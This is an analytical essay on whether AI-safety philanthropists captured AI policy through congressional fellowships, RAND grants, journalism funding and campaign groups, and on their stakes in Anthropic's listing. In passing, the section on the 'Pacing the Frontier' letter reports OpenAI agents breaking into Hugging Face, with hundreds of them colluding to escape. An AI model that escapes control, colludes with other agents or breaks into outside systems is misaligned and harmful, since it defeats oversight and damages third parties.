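In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 13 October 2023), Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in temporary government jobs. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first cohort. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just unveiled an AI licensing plan with Senator Josh Hawley, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

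Bordelon took several of these facts from Horizon's own website. Sage Lazzaro's Fortune piece *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) summarised his article and described Open Philanthropy as "covertly" wielding influence. Bordelon had not used that word, and it is too strong for a programme that published its fellows' biographies.

The fellows' work is less clear. Heinrich's spokesperson said that his fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said that his fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee had since hired its fellow full-time, but an aide said the fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply.

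Bordelon concluded that fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. His evidence was an Open Philanthropy web page that mentioned drafting legislation, and photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI. This proves that the fellows had access, but not that they had influence, because he reported no passage that a fellow had written and no position that a senator had changed on a fellow's advice. The licensing plan was the most likely place to find such evidence, but three years later Congress still had not enacted the plan.

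Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws from which their backers might gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee paying for foreign policy experts on Capitol Hill through a seemingly independent foundation. Both men were describing a conflict of interest, which can exist even if no fellow ever influenced a bill.

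Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and he rejected the idea that money motivated its funders or grantees. On screening, however, Bordelon cited an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also promised "ideological diversity" there and required no particular worldview, but the wording was no longer on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

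Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, raised a different concern in Bordelon's article. They feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. They also expected licensing to entrench the largest companies, which Levine disputed. Bordelon supported the claim about distraction with the critics' opinions, but did not identify any bill on bias or privacy that had failed because of the fellows.

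### Other people's fellows

Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other organisations fund technical fellows in Congress, naming TechCongress, which places technologists there, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has sent scientists since the 1970s. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay these fellows' salaries. In December of that year, Bordelon himself reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the AAAS.

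Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and a heavy investor in AI companies, had built a similar network. In *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center described how Schmidt's philanthropic initiative had indirectly paid the salaries of staff at the White House science office, including an official who became its chief of staff. Venkatasubramanian thought Open Philanthropy was using "the same playbook".

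So Horizon's arrangement was legal and fairly ordinary, which is a good answer to anyone who calls it a plot. It does not answer Stretton, whose rule would also bar the companies' fellows. Horizon also differs from the AAAS in that its initial funding came from a single pair of donors with a definite view about AI. The AAAS, a scientific society that supports fellows from many disciplines, has less of a stake in what any of them thinks about licensing.

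Two years after Politico's article, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original $2.9 million grant. Levine had refused to say how much Horizon had received since that first grant. The Examiner presented Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as two supporters, although the money came from the same couple. It also counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which weakens the claim that the programme is an arm of one party.

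The Examiner came closer than Politico to naming a policy that a fellow may have shaped. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. Even if the fellow wrote the whole bill, it would be weak evidence of capture, because giving American buyers priority would also have helped American start-ups that needed chips. Congress left the measure out of that year's defence act.

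Horizon replied that it took no policy positions and that the host organisation directed each fellow's work. A source close to the institute said that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and that some had published essays against its apocalyptic arguments. Stretton's criticism in the Examiner repeats the quotation he gave Politico in 2023, so it is not a second independent ethics opinion.

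### RAND, from a licensing plan to a presidential order

Bordelon also wrote about the RAND Corporation, a research institute that has advised the American government for decades. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could spend both grants at his discretion. He had overseen technology and national security policy in Biden's White House. Before that, he was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Open Philanthropy had started with $55 million.

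On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay's founder. He attached a detailed proposal for licensing that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems and claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that the proposal was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet.

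RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email. He said Alstott had wanted discretion because the document was not final, and that strict guidelines kept funders from influencing RAND's analysis. The email is the best document in Bordelon's article because it shows a researcher at a grantee promoting a particular rule to the people who draft laws, though the proposal did not become law. But it is weak evidence that the grant produced the proposal. Alstott had finished enough of it to show dozens of offices in the same month as the AI grant, so he had probably settled on licensing before the money could have paid for the idea. Open Philanthropy may have funded RAND partly because people there already thought this way.

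President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, took effect and, among other things, required developers to report to the government about models trained with computing power above a very high threshold. Politico reported in December that RAND researchers had been a "driving force" behind the reporting requirements, in the words of the summary reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023). Matheny and Alstott were among those who worked on them, according to Best of AI's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*.

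RAND has admitted much of this. Matheny told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had fed into new export controls and an important executive action due from the White House the following week, according to the Examiner's article on Horizon. Hiday acknowledged that RAND staff had a role in drafting, according to CryptoRank's *RAND's role in shaping Biden's AI policy*, and called it part of RAND's job of sharing research with policymakers. At the October meeting, an employee worried that the connection with Open Philanthropy might damage RAND's reputation for rigour and objectivity.

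According to Liberty Nation, an AI researcher told Politico that RAND had been the "initial recommender" of key provisions of the order, and that its work was therefore an influence operation rather than technical assistance. If the researcher is right, RAND changed the order's content instead of just helping the administration write down what it already wanted, and this is the clearest case in any of the investigations of a donor-funded group shaping an official decision.

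It is harder to establish whether the donors' money made the difference. Matheny and Alstott were recent colleagues of the officials who wanted the advice, and they would have known whom to call without a grant. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter interview, Bordelon said it was not necessarily uncommon for people to move straight from the White House to a think tank, as they had. About two-thirds of the $15.5 million was for biosecurity, although the order also dealt with biological risks. I think the grants gave RAND more people and time for the work, but no one has shown that the reporting requirement depended on them. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

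In a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024, Senator Cruz argued that RAND had played an outsized role in an order that would "protect powerful and established AI companies" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter's passage on the extent of RAND's involvement relies on Politico's story, so it is not independent confirmation of that story.

CSET received the largest sums. Bordelon reported that it got $42 million in 2021 on top of the original $55 million, while Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026) puts the later sum at $38.9 million. A CSET spokesperson told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor but that the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) returned to CSET, covering Matheny and Ben Buchanan, another CSET veteran who had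 joined the Biden administration. It cautioned that their ties did not mean that the think tank or its donors had dictated their opinions. That caution is right, and it also applies to most of the reporting on RAND.

### The standards agency and the British summit

In December 2023, leading members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to which Biden's order had given much of the work on AI safety standards. They asked how NIST would choose the outside organisations it planned to fund for AI safety research, and complained that work in the field was often self-referential and had not faced enough outside criticism.

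The letter was a warning about awards that NIST had not yet made, so it is not evidence that a donor had bought one. It also casts some doubt on the idea that fellows control the offices that host them, because Bordelon had reported two months earlier that a Horizon fellow worked at the House Science Committee, and a committee spokesperson had confirmed it.

Politico's reporters in London had described a similar network in Britain earlier that autumn. The government's white paper of March 2023 had described existential risk only as "high impact, low probability". Within six months the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had used the phrase "existential risks" in speeches, set up an AI safety taskforce and called an international summit. Politico reported that people associated with effective altruism had helped drive the change.

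The British government did change its position quickly, but advocacy may not have been the only cause. The white paper came out in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4, and in May hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Donors had a role in that too, because the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. But funding the organiser does not mean that donors bought the signatories' views. If this was capture, it worked by persuading the government to adopt a worldview. The immediate results were a summit and a research taskforce, neither of which imposed any requirements on start-ups.

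### Paying for journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to spend months in established newsrooms covering AI. In late 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* listed Tarbell's donors and reviewed what its 2025 fellows had written for Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian, NBC News and others. AI safety and regulation were among the fellows' most frequent topics. They also wrote about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, bigotry in AI models, cheating and data centres' electricity use.

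The Examiner treated the fellows' stories as the kind effective altruists would welcome. Two years earlier, Raji and Venkatasubramanian had accused the same donors of steering attention away from the harms of existing systems, yet the fellows covered several of the harms on Raji's list. One of these suspicions could still be right, but together they suggest that almost any critical coverage of AI will look like the donors' work to someone who already suspects them. The Examiner did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same newspapers, so its review cannot show that the fellowship changed the coverage. It conceded that negative headlines attract more readers anyway.

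Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, told the Examiner that fellows and their newsrooms had complete autonomy. NBC disclosed the connection when its fellow wrote about OpenAI's legal tactics against critics, including the Future of Life Institute, which had given Tarbell money. Tarbell has also said that it judges applicants on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". But when it recruited for the year beginning in September 2025, it said its ideal applicants wanted a career in journalism and were concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. In an appeal to donors on the funding site Manifund, it also listed journalists' scepticism about transformative AI among the problems it wanted to address.

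*The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, makes the argument about selection better than the newspapers have. It compares Tarbell's donors to a patron who never tells a painter what to paint, but hires only painters who already paint what he likes. It calls this selection power, which would get round Crosson's defence, because nobody needs to edit a story whose author was chosen for his views. The writer then applied for a Tarbell grant and said a refusal would mean that the centre purchases a viewpoint. A refusal would mean very little, since most applicants for most grants fail. A fair test would compare the views of successful and unsuccessful applicants with similar records.

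In September 2026 the Examiner's accusation became more pointed when Hudson Crozier wrote, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. The grant records support part of this. According to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a database entry compiled from public sources, the centre had received just under $26 million from 11 funders by the autumn of 2026, with 89 percent from Coefficient Giving and 8 percent from Jaan Tallinn. Neither Anthropic nor any other AI company is on the list. "Allies" must therefore mean donors who invested in Anthropic, and whether these donors gain when Anthropic does is a separate question.

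The word also suggests that the groups are on Anthropic's side, but at least one of the donors' grantees was not. The Center for AI Safety, which had received an early grant from Moskovitz, published a statement called "MisAnthropic" on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the centre declared Anthropic was not a safe AI company and accused it of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

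Tarbell expanded that October, promising to spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027. Tani (2026) first reported the plan in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. The first grants went to two projects at NPR, the American public radio network. *Machine Gods*, a podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, received $480,000, and NPR's Power and Influence team received $250,000.

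Freedom Bunker presented the podcast grant as part of a larger story about Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a woman whom the Wall Street Journal had linked to Chinese intelligence. The Journal later said that those links might be only circumstantial, and Nvidia's board reinstated him. Five of the podcast's first 11 episodes were about Huang, and Transformer, a newsletter that Tarbell publishes, had called on him to resign three days before he did. Freedom Bunker left readers to draw their own conclusion from the fact that Huang opposed strict limits on chip exports to China and Anthropic favoured them.

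This is the weakest of the inferences about Tarbell, although the payments and the episodes are real. The allegations came from the Journal, and an AI podcast would have covered a scandal that removed the head of one of the world's most valuable companies at length, whoever funded the podcast. Freedom Bunker does not identify any change in export policy that followed. Its complaint about disclosure is fair. Transformer's ethics page names Coefficient Giving as its main funder, but the call for Huang's resignation did not mention this, and Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic was at least relevant to an attack on Anthropic's opponent in the export dispute.

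### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, about 1,300 employees of the leading American labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the government to slow down automated AI development. A week earlier, the public had learned that OpenAI's experimental agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, The Stanford Review, a student publication, called the letter part of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a slowdown.

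The Review's evidence is mostly biographical. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support. The Review traced Guidelight's leaders to earlier jobs at groups close to effective altruism, and Encode's money to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. It then traced similar ties for the people who wrote an independent report on the break-in, including who had once dated or shared a house with whom. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025.

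Most of these connections are probably accurate, but the Review contains errors. It says Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but he co-founded it and Max Tegmark leads it. It also says that more than 1,200 agents colluded to escape, whereas the evaluators at METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 joined the attack. The Review doesn't quote a reply from any of the groups it names.

Its chronology is a bigger problem. The Review presents Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act as an early step in the campaign, but Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July, five days before the letter appeared, so the letter cannot have caused it. His press release cited the break-in. The safety groups did not arrange for OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The Review describes organised people who moved fast when an event seemed to prove them right, which is how most advocacy works.

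The evidence for coordination is stronger in Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his departure on X, from an account less than a week old. Encode's general counsel was among the first to repost him. Wilcox (2026) adds in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for him. So somebody planned the publicity, and reporters who presented it as spontaneous were wrong. But this doesn't show that anyone planned the resignation itself, and even Amuse on X, which accepts most of the accusation, concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

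The Review ends by questioning the network's "ultimate motives" but identifies neither a motive nor a beneficiary. It also admits that the proposed slowdown might well reduce the danger. It therefore describes a movement but doesn't show regulatory capture.

### The bills that a campaign group helped to write

The most direct link between a donor-funded group and the text of a bill came from a self-published article. *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (Ji, 2026) examined two bills of September 2026, one British and one American, that would ban the development of superintelligence. The headline was wrong, and Ji corrected it in November. According to TIME, the campaign group ControlAI wrote the British bill and only consulted on the American one. Ji also acknowledged in the correction that Alex Sobel, the British sponsor, had thanked ControlAI in the House of Commons,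 although neither sponsor stated in press materials who had written the text. ControlAI's only publicly named funder is Tallinn.

Unlike in the other cases, the group influenced the wording of these bills. Without ControlAI, there would presumably have been a different British bill, or none. But both bills have only been introduced, and they would forbid what Anthropic and OpenAI say they are trying to build. Ji still thinks the leading labs would benefit, partly because the American bill's definition covers any system that someone could easily modify to gain the forbidden abilities. A developer who released open weights could therefore face up to 20 years in prison for what other people did with them. This is a serious objection to the drafting but weaker evidence of capture, because a donor who wanted to protect an early investment in Anthropic would have been unwise to fund a campaign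 to outlaw the company's main goal.

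## Do the donors gain when a leading lab gains?

Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both fund safety groups and both bought shares in Anthropic in 2021, so in one sense they gain whenever the company does. But a donor who has given his shares to a charity cannot spend the gain on himself. He may still want the price to rise because the charity could then make larger grants, and the groups that depend on those grants may want the same. Accusers tend not to separate these interests from one another, or from friendships, board seats and one marriage.

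### From a grant to a shareholding

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. It received no shares because OpenAI was a nonprofit, but Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, got a seat on OpenAI's board. He expected the partnership to matter more than the funding itself. When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

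Open Philanthropy got no stake in the for-profit company that OpenAI created in 2019 and no return on its $30 million grant, so the grant was not an investment. The grant did help to build a leading lab, and some critics fault Open Philanthropy for that instead. Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to a New York Times article of 19 November 2026 (long extract reposted by Matrice Jacobine, 2026, in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*).

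Anthropic, by contrast, raised $124 million in May 2021, after the Amodeis and five colleagues left OpenAI to found it. Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, who was building his own network of advisers in Washington, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million the following year. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors, so that stake no longer gives any safety group an interest in Anthropic.

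Reporters have investigated Moskovitz's shares much more than Tallinn's, although it is, if anything, less clear whether Tallinn stands to profit. He is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel of recommenders assesses applicants before he and other donors pay for the grants. American securities rules require a company going public to name anyone who owns more than 5 percent of a class of its voting shares, so an early investor with less can be left off that list. The best evidence that profit does not motivate Tallinn is his support for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence.

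### People with a foot on each side

Karnofsky has the closest tie. He married Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, and The Standard describes him as Dario Amodei's former roommate. In 2023, while still at Open Philanthropy, he disclosed a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife. He left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 to help shape its safety strategy. Anthropic did not announce the hire, and Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported it in Fortune after he updated his LinkedIn profile.

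The household's financial interest is now very large. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on the amended prospectus, reports that Daniela Amodei held about 241 million shares at the end of September 2026. They were worth $20 billion at the offering price of $83. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, that she and the other co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth. If she gives away 80 percent, she will still have about $4 billion.

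For several years, Karnofsky was a leader of the biggest funder of AI policy groups while his household had a large holding in the labs that those policies would govern. That is a serious conflict of interest, and disclosure does not remove it. The holding gave him a possible motive to favour the labs, and his position gave him the opportunity. To show capture, an accuser would need to find a grant that he favoured because it would help Anthropic at its rivals' expense, and nobody has produced one. The holding was also worth far less when he could still influence grants. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion when Fortune reported that it had hired him, a year after he left the funder, and $965 billion in May 2026.

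Luke Muehlhauser's conflict of interest was more about duty than money. He oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance and policy, and he sat on Anthropic's board from 2021 until May 2024. Directors have a legal duty to their company, so he owed loyalty to Anthropic while choosing which outside groups to pay for advice on regulating companies like it. Open Philanthropy's investments in Washington that Politico described in 2023, including the first Horizon cohort and the RAND grants, fall within those years. Moskovitz had a weaker form of the same conflict as a board observer, who attends meetings but has no vote.

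Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, was one of the first members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to keep its public mission in view. Anthropic wrote in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that the trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested". They can elect and remove a majority of the directors through a special class of shares with no economic rights. Matheny would have gained no money from a rise in Anthropic's value. But he was a trustee in October 2023, when RAND was helping the White House with Biden's executive order. He left that December, and Anthropic said this was to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. An official taking advice from RAND in those months should have known that he was a trustee.

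None of these people still holds the same position. Karnofsky now works for the lab instead of the funder, Muehlhauser has left the board, and Matheny has left the trust. The trust's newest member is Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The ties still matter for judging the grants of 2021 to 2024, when most of the groups now under attack grew.

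### Where Moskovitz's shares are

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, told the New York Times that they did so to avoid profiting personally from a sale on the public market. He would not name the nonprofit.

The estimates of the stake's size come from Forbes, as reported in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million and later put it at up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic. Protos dates the $500 million to November 2025, but investors had valued Anthropic at $183 billion two months earlier, which would make 0.8 percent worth nearly $1.5 billion. The two estimates agree if $500 million was the stake's value when it was transferred, because Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion, and 0.8 percent of that is $480 million. If the November 2025 date is right,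 the stake was closer to 0.3 percent, and every sum based on the 0.8 percent figure shrinks by about two-thirds.

Good Ventures is the obvious candidate for the unnamed nonprofit, because it is the couple's foundation and Moskovitz wrote, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation". Its latest tax return available in September 2026 neither confirms nor rules this out. Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion in assets and listed hundreds of public stocks by name, but it grouped private holdings into broad categories and did not name Anthropic. The return also probably covered 2024, before the transfer, because a foundation that takes the usual extension files its return for a calendar year the following November.

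A holder of 0.8 percent is far below the level at which Anthropic must identify him in its filings. The terms of the offering do show who sold shares in it, however. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that existing shareholders would sell 23,648,646 shares. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), each of the seven co-founders was selling about 3.38 million, which together accounts for the whole amount. Therefore neither the couple's nonprofit nor Tallinn sold any shares in the offering.

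The shares began trading on 19 November. The offering closed the next day, when Anthropic (2026) reported a total of 1.127 billion shares, including all the additional shares the underwriters had an option to buy. At $83 each, the shares total $93.5 billion.

### Kevin Bass's loop

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside the labs, Substack writer Kevin Bass wrote on X that he had audited Anthropic's finances and found "a regulatory capture machine that cannot be turned off" (kevinnbass, 2026). He called for a congressional investigation. The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos reported on it, and Protos said it had not verified the claim.

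According to Bass, Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, where they make up most of the portfolio. Good Ventures funds METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, and the Tarbell Center, whose journalists warn about AI. Bass argues that the warnings help Anthropic by making the models look powerful and bringing regulation closer, so its shares rise, the foundation has more to give, and the warnings get louder. Bass concludes that nobody in the network can risk stopping, because if Anthropic failed, many of METR's funders would fail with it.

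Several of these steps go beyond the evidence. No public filing places the shares in Good Ventures, although Moskovitz's words suggest they are there. Bass's own figures also contradict the claim that the shares were most of the portfolio. He valued the stake at more than $7.7 billion in September, and Good Ventures' other assets were about $10 billion, so the stake would have been a little over two-fifths of the total. At the November offering price it might have reached half. The foundation would also survive if Anthropic failed, because it would still have the other $10 billion or so, most of which came from Facebook.

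Bass's argument describes a loop only if alarm raises Anthropic's value. Otherwise, he has described only a successful investment that pays for more safety work. He gives no estimate of the effect, and the share price doesn't show one. The offering price in November, after months of frightening headlines, was 41 percent above what investors had paid in May, but Anthropic's revenue also grew several times over during the year, which is enough to explain a higher price. The offering also came in 25 to 45 percent below the valuation of $2 trillion or more that bankers and investors had been discussing in early October, depending on how one counts the shares.

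Moskovitz answered that he and his wife get "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. Both replies can be true and still leave a large part of the charge unanswered. Bass complained about the size of the grant budget, while Moskovitz addressed what he can spend on himself. Berger's reply is narrower still, since it hardly matters to the grantees which of the couple's organisations holds the shares.

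### What a 0.8 percent stake is worth

If Forbes's upper estimate is right, the endowment held 0.8 percent of Anthropic. At the May valuation of $965 billion, that stake was worth about $7.7 billion, and every 1 percent rise in the company's value added $77 million to the endowment.

The price of a single share is a safer basis for updating this to the listing, because newspapers gave the company two values. At $83 a share, the 13.2 billion existing shares are worth $1.1 trillion. Adding employees' options and unvested shares, and shares reserved for future grants, brings the total to $1.5 trillion. Buyers in the May round paid $58.90 a share, adjusted for a later split, so a holder who neither bought nor sold gained 41 percent.

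| If the stake was 0.8 percent in May 2026 | At the May price, $58.90 | At the November price, $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stake | $7.7 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Gain from a 1 percent rise | $77 million | $109 million |
| Loss from a 20 percent fall | $1.5 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Yearly grants lost after such a fall, at a 5 percent payout | $77 million | $109 million |

The last row matters because foundations typically spend only part of their endowment each year. American private foundations must pay out about 5 percent of their assets annually, and some pay out more. At 5 percent, a one-off gain of $77 million supports less than $4 million a year in extra grants.

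Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL. That averages about $650 million a year. If, for example, AI receives a quarter of that, or $160 million a year, then a 1 percent rise in Anthropic's value adds about half a year's AI grants to the endowment, and a 20 percent fall removes nearly ten years' worth.

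By the same figures, the foundation gets less than a cent of every dollar that Anthropic gains, so advocacy would have to raise the company's value by $125 for each dollar spent before the foundation broke even. To recover $160 million, it would need to add $20 billion, which is 2 percent of Anthropic's $965 billion value. Technology shares often move that much in a day. A financial motive is therefore possible, and the gain would be very hard to detect in the share price.

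Funding advocacy is still an odd way for donors to enrich themselves or a foundation. The Anthropic stake grew about fifteenfold between early 2025 and May 2026, so a donor who cared only about the size of the endowment would have done far better to buy more shares than to fund think tanks, fellowships and journalists. The timing also counts against a profit motive, since Open Philanthropy began funding CSET in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed.

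The cost of a slowdown is less certain than the arithmetic suggests, because the 20 percent is an assumption. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A limit on such work that applied only to Anthropic would probably cost its shareholders a great deal. A limit on every company might cost them less, and might even benefit them if it kept weaker rivals from catching up. On the day the shares began trading, Moskovitz said in his statement to the New York Times that Anthropic "and everyone else on the frontier should slow down". If he is wrong about the danger and the slowdown hurts the company, his foundation loses billions. If the slowdown protects Anthropic's lead, the foundation could gain, which would support Bass's argument. Knowing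 that the foundation has a stake is not enough to predict which would happen.

### Profit, budget and dependence

Personal profit is the easiest of the three interests to judge. If Moskovitz and Tuna have irrevocably given the shares to a charity, they cannot get the money back, whatever Anthropic is worth. They may have had a tax deduction, but that depends on the shares' value at the time of the gift. If Levine's account is right, the claim that Moskovitz funds alarm about AI to make himself richer is false. A similar claim could be true of people who still own shares, including Anthropic's founders and staff.

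A larger grant budget also benefits donors, even though they don't keep the money. Philanthropists like to see their causes well funded, and influence comes with the money. But this interest isn't specific to AI safety. A rise in Anthropic's shares would also help the malaria prevention and farm animal welfare programmes that Coefficient Giving funds. A university whose endowment includes oil companies has the same kind of interest. People would expect its scientists to declare it when they write about climate policy, but few would conclude from it alone that their research was fraudulent.

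Institutional dependence concerns the groups that receive the grants, and it can arise without anyone wanting anything improper. A group that gets most of its money from one source has to consider what happens if that funding stops. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, explains this worry well without the conspiracy Bass alleges. Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that examined OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the labs increasingly depends on their valuations. If the labs' share prices collapsed, there would be less money for checking them, possibly when they were under the most pressure to cut corners.

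In the couple's case, if the unnamed nonprofit and Good Ventures together hold about $21 billion, half of it in Anthropic, then a halving of Anthropic's share price would cut the total by a quarter. Grantees would notice the loss but would not be ruined by it, and no single evaluator or newsletter controls the events that would cause it. It is hard to see a METR researcher softening a finding to protect a few million dollars a year in somebody else's payout.

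Funding is more likely to put pressure on what grantees dare to say about the funder's friends. The visible evidence goes against Bass. Moskovitz publicly criticises Anthropic's speed, so a grantee who wanted to please him would have little reason to flatter the company. The Center for AI Safety, an old grantee, called Anthropic unsafe on the eve of its listing. But that is evidence from one group on one day, and the group may have spoken freely because it had other money. Funders' favour is hard to observe from outside because grants that are never made leave no record.

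### The next donors work at the labs

Moskovitz's stake will soon look small beside the Anthropic shares that others have pledged or could donate. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised 80 percent of their shares to charity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth $55 billion to $75 billion depending on which share count applies, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Its 5,300 employees hold options and unvested shares that were worth around $230 billion before tax by Freedom Bunker's figures, though they have yet to earn some of that. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares, but many employees cannot sell or donate most of their holdings until the spring of 2027.

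Berger expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His estimate, given to Semafor before Anthropic listed, assumes that OpenAI lists too. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated a similar figure, at least $37 billion, in May. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, predicts that the two listings will create the world's largest charitable organisations. These forecasters either hope for the money or write about it. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away their whole fortunes.

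Much of it will not go to AI policy. The charities preparing for it include GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and the Wild Animal Initiative. But if even 2 percent of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $800 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving has averaged across all its causes.

These donors' fortunes are tied much more closely to a lab's success than Moskovitz's are. An Anthropic engineer who gives to a safety group draws a salary from Anthropic and keeps some of her shares. If the company does well, she profits personally and has more to give away. She may also fully believe the warnings. The donors whom critics call allies of Anthropic have so far been outside investors, but after the spring they may well include Anthropic's own staff.

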